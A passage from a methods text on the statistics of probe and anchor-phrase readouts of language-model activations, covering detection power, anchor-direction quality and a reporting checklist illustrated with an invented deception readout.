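- the activations form bell-shaped clusters with the same spread;
- the cluster of unmarked texts lies midway between the two marked ones;
- unmarked texts carry no information about the label;
- the test uses the best possible direction on separate, balanced test data.

The midpoint assumption held fairly well in 22 of the 24 combinations. The assumption about unmarked texts is less safe, because a gender probe trained without the unmarked sentences still separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female professions in them, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. The labels were random, so this did not affect the main results, but it could affect results on real data.

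The short formula for α* is also wrong when s is large. Hai and Li measured values of s from about 8 to 40 on their template sentences. With s = 10 and 300 texts, the formula gives 3%, but even perfectly separated markers need to appear in about 8% of the texts because the unmarked texts add noise. On synthetic data, trained probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical fraction because they also had to learn the direction.

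For anchor phrases, σ₀ is the most useful part because it applies to any fixed score. If the concept-only and neither groups have 100 texts each, σ₀ is √(201/120,000), or 0.041, and the true AUROC has to be about 0.5 + 2.49 × 0.041 = 0.60 for an 80% chance of detection. A readout with a true AUROC of 0.55 would pass only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 410 texts in each group.

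Testing on more texts can't correct a bad anchor direction. After the researcher rescales the activations to have equal spread in every direction, an anchor direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the best direction halves the effective separation s, so the test needs about four times as many texts. If the cosine is zero, the readout will detect nothing at any sample size, even if the model represents the concept clearly. A negative result from a large test is therefore evidence against the readout, but only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

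### What to state about a readout

Other people can check a readout only if they can rebuild it and repeat the tests. The table lists what a write-up should include, with example entries for an invented deception readout.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The writer tries to make someone believe something false; discussing lies doesn't count |
| Model and activations | Exact model version, layer 20, all tokens except the first |
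| Anchors and baseline | Every phrase in full, with any prompt template |
| Score | Cosine after subtracting the mean of 5,000 chat messages; maximum over tokens |
| Threshold | 0.21, which 5% of 2,000 separate honest messages exceed |
| Word baselines | AUROC 0.86 for the keyword list, 0.91 for bag-of-words, 0.93 for the readout |
| Four groups | 95, 60, 70 and 5 flagged out of 100 |
| Other directions | Results for two new anchor sets, 20 control concepts and 199 random directions |
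| Formats | Separate results for emails, chats and reports |
| Choices tried | 32 layers, two pooling rules and three drafts of the anchors |
| Smallest detectable effect | AUROC of 0.60 between the concept-only and neither groups |
| Causal claim | None, because the researcher did not ablate the direction |

To judge how much of the AUROC could come from picking the best of many versions, readers need to know which choices were tried. Publishing the test texts with their individual scores also lets others try a different threshold or a better keyword list without running the model again.
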